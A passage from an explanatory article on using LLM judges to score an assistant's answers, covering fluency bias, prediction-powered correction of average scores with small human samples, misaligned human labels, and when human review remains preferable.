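Suppose the company now makes its judge quote the policy for every claim before scoring, and tests it on 50 new questions. The average scores are 4.7 for accurate fluent answers, 4.4 for accurate awkward ones, 1.9 for inaccurate fluent ones and 1.7 for inaccurate awkward ones. Accuracy now raises the score by 2.75 points and fluency by 0.25. With the same standard deviations as before, the intervals are 2.49 to 3.01 for accuracy and 0.02 to 0.48 for fluency. The judge passes, although it probably still scores fluent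 text slightly higher.

### Correcting an average with a small human sample

Sometimes the company needs only the assistant's average accuracy. In that case it can use a biased judge, provided people score a random sample of the answers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate the judge's average error from that sample and subtract it:

corrected average = judge's average on the unlabelled answers − average of (judge's score − human score) on the labelled answers

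Suppose the judge gives 5,000 answers an average of 4.1. Specialists score another 100 and average 3.4, while the judge averages 4.2 on the same 100. The judge is about 0.8 points too generous, so the corrected average is 3.3. For n labelled and N unlabelled answers, the 95% interval is:

corrected average ± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the judge's scores / N)

If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.9 and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the interval is 3.12 to 3.48. The 100 human scores alone, with a standard deviation of 1.2, give an interval of 3.16 to 3.64. Adding the judge's scores makes the interval about a quarter narrower.

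The size of that gain depends on how well the judge's scores correlate with the human ones. With r for that correlation, Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth:

effective labels = n / (1 − r² × (1 − n / total number of answers))

The figures in the example imply a correlation of about 0.66 (an r² of about 0.44), so the 100 labels combined with the judge's scores give about the same precision as 175 labels alone. Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge not worth using if its r² is below 0.2.

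A poor judge makes the method less useful but doesn't bias the result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves this for yes-or-no scores at any sample size. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) adds a weight that reduces the judge's influence when its scores are uninformative, and finds that the result is then essentially never worse than using the human labels alone. Arawjo warns that this can fail with very few labels, and advises at least 30 per system compared, with 15 as the minimum. Researchers must choose the answers to label at random and should not use them to improve the judge's prompt.

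The correction is necessary even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons in which two systems were equally good but the judge was biased. On five-point ratings, the risk of finding a false difference was greatest when several common agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because such a judge's ratings have little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one system looks statistically significant.

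One of Arawjo's demonstrations uses synthetic data, so the right answer is known, and a judge that rewards length. A new prompt made an AI assistant's feedback shorter and 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but the judge scored the new version 0.08 points lower. The judge's agreement with human labels was still 0.83. With 15 human labels for each version, the corrected estimate was an improvement of 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32. The correction did not require knowing that the judge favored long text.

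### Why the correction can recover the wrong quality

The formula for the corrected average adds the judge's average score once and subtracts it once. These two terms cancel on average, leaving the average human score. The method therefore estimates the average score the annotators would have given if they had scored every answer. If they scored fluency but called it accuracy, the method gives an unbiased estimate of fluency.

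Hosking's crowd workers reported factual errors in 2.2% of assertive answers, while a closer check found them in 24.6%. If a company used labels like these to correct its judge's error rate, the corrected rate would be close to 2.2%, even if the judge had found the true rate. Collecting more such labels would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

The original paper on the method calls the human labels "gold-standard", and Arawjo leaves construct validity to other work, so the specialists' recheck matters more than the correction. If the specialists compared each claim with the policy page, the corrected average is a good estimate of accuracy.

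The correction also doesn't change individual scores. The fluent but wrong answer still gets 4.1, so the company can't use the method to choose between two answers, block a bad one or train the assistant.

### Do people and judges find the same items hard?

For decisions about individual answers, the company could let the judge handle easy cases and send hard ones to people, but it would need to know which cases are hard for the judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these are the same cases that people find hard. It compared SummEval's eight human raters with 17 open models of up to 14 billion parameters.

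For each group, they fitted the same kind of model that Sunkavalli used for essays, and counted a case as hard when the actual ratings were far from the model's predictions. People and judges agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a rank correlation of 0.37, but hardly at all about which cases were hard (0.09). Using only the expert raters and the larger judge models raised the correlation for quality to 0.69, but the correlation for hardness stayed at 0.09.

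Consistency, which requires checking the summary against its article, was hard to score for the automated judges in 74.7% of cases and for people in 50.8%. Coherence was hard for the judges in 34.8% of cases and for people in 57.3%. A company that asked people which answers were difficult to score would therefore often send the wrong ones for review.

A case can count as "hard" even when the judges are right. The model gives each summary a single quality value across all four criteria. If a summary reads well but misstates its article, a judge that correctly gives it high fluency and low consistency will be far from the model's predictions, and the case will count as hard. Some of the result for consistency may therefore come from judges that separate consistency well from the other criteria. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may partly reflect structure the model leaves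 out.

They also tried to predict which cases would be easy for people but hard for judges, using features such as length and the number of digits and negations. Given one such case and one other, the predictor ranked them correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictor is too weak to decide which answers can safely go without review. The company could use it to choose extra answers for people to check, alongside a random sample that shows what the predictor misses.

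### When human review is still the better choice

If the company has only a few hundred answers to assess, specialists can mark them all in less time than it takes to validate a judge. Human review is also better when the judge fails the crossed test or when the policy page doesn't settle the question.

Human review is most justified when one wrong score could do serious harm. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the essay judges was fit to make pass-or-fail decisions unaided, even after calibration. A judge with a small remaining fluency effect may be good enough for the router company to track average accuracy from month to month, but a specialist should still check an answer about how to open a power supply before a customer sees it.
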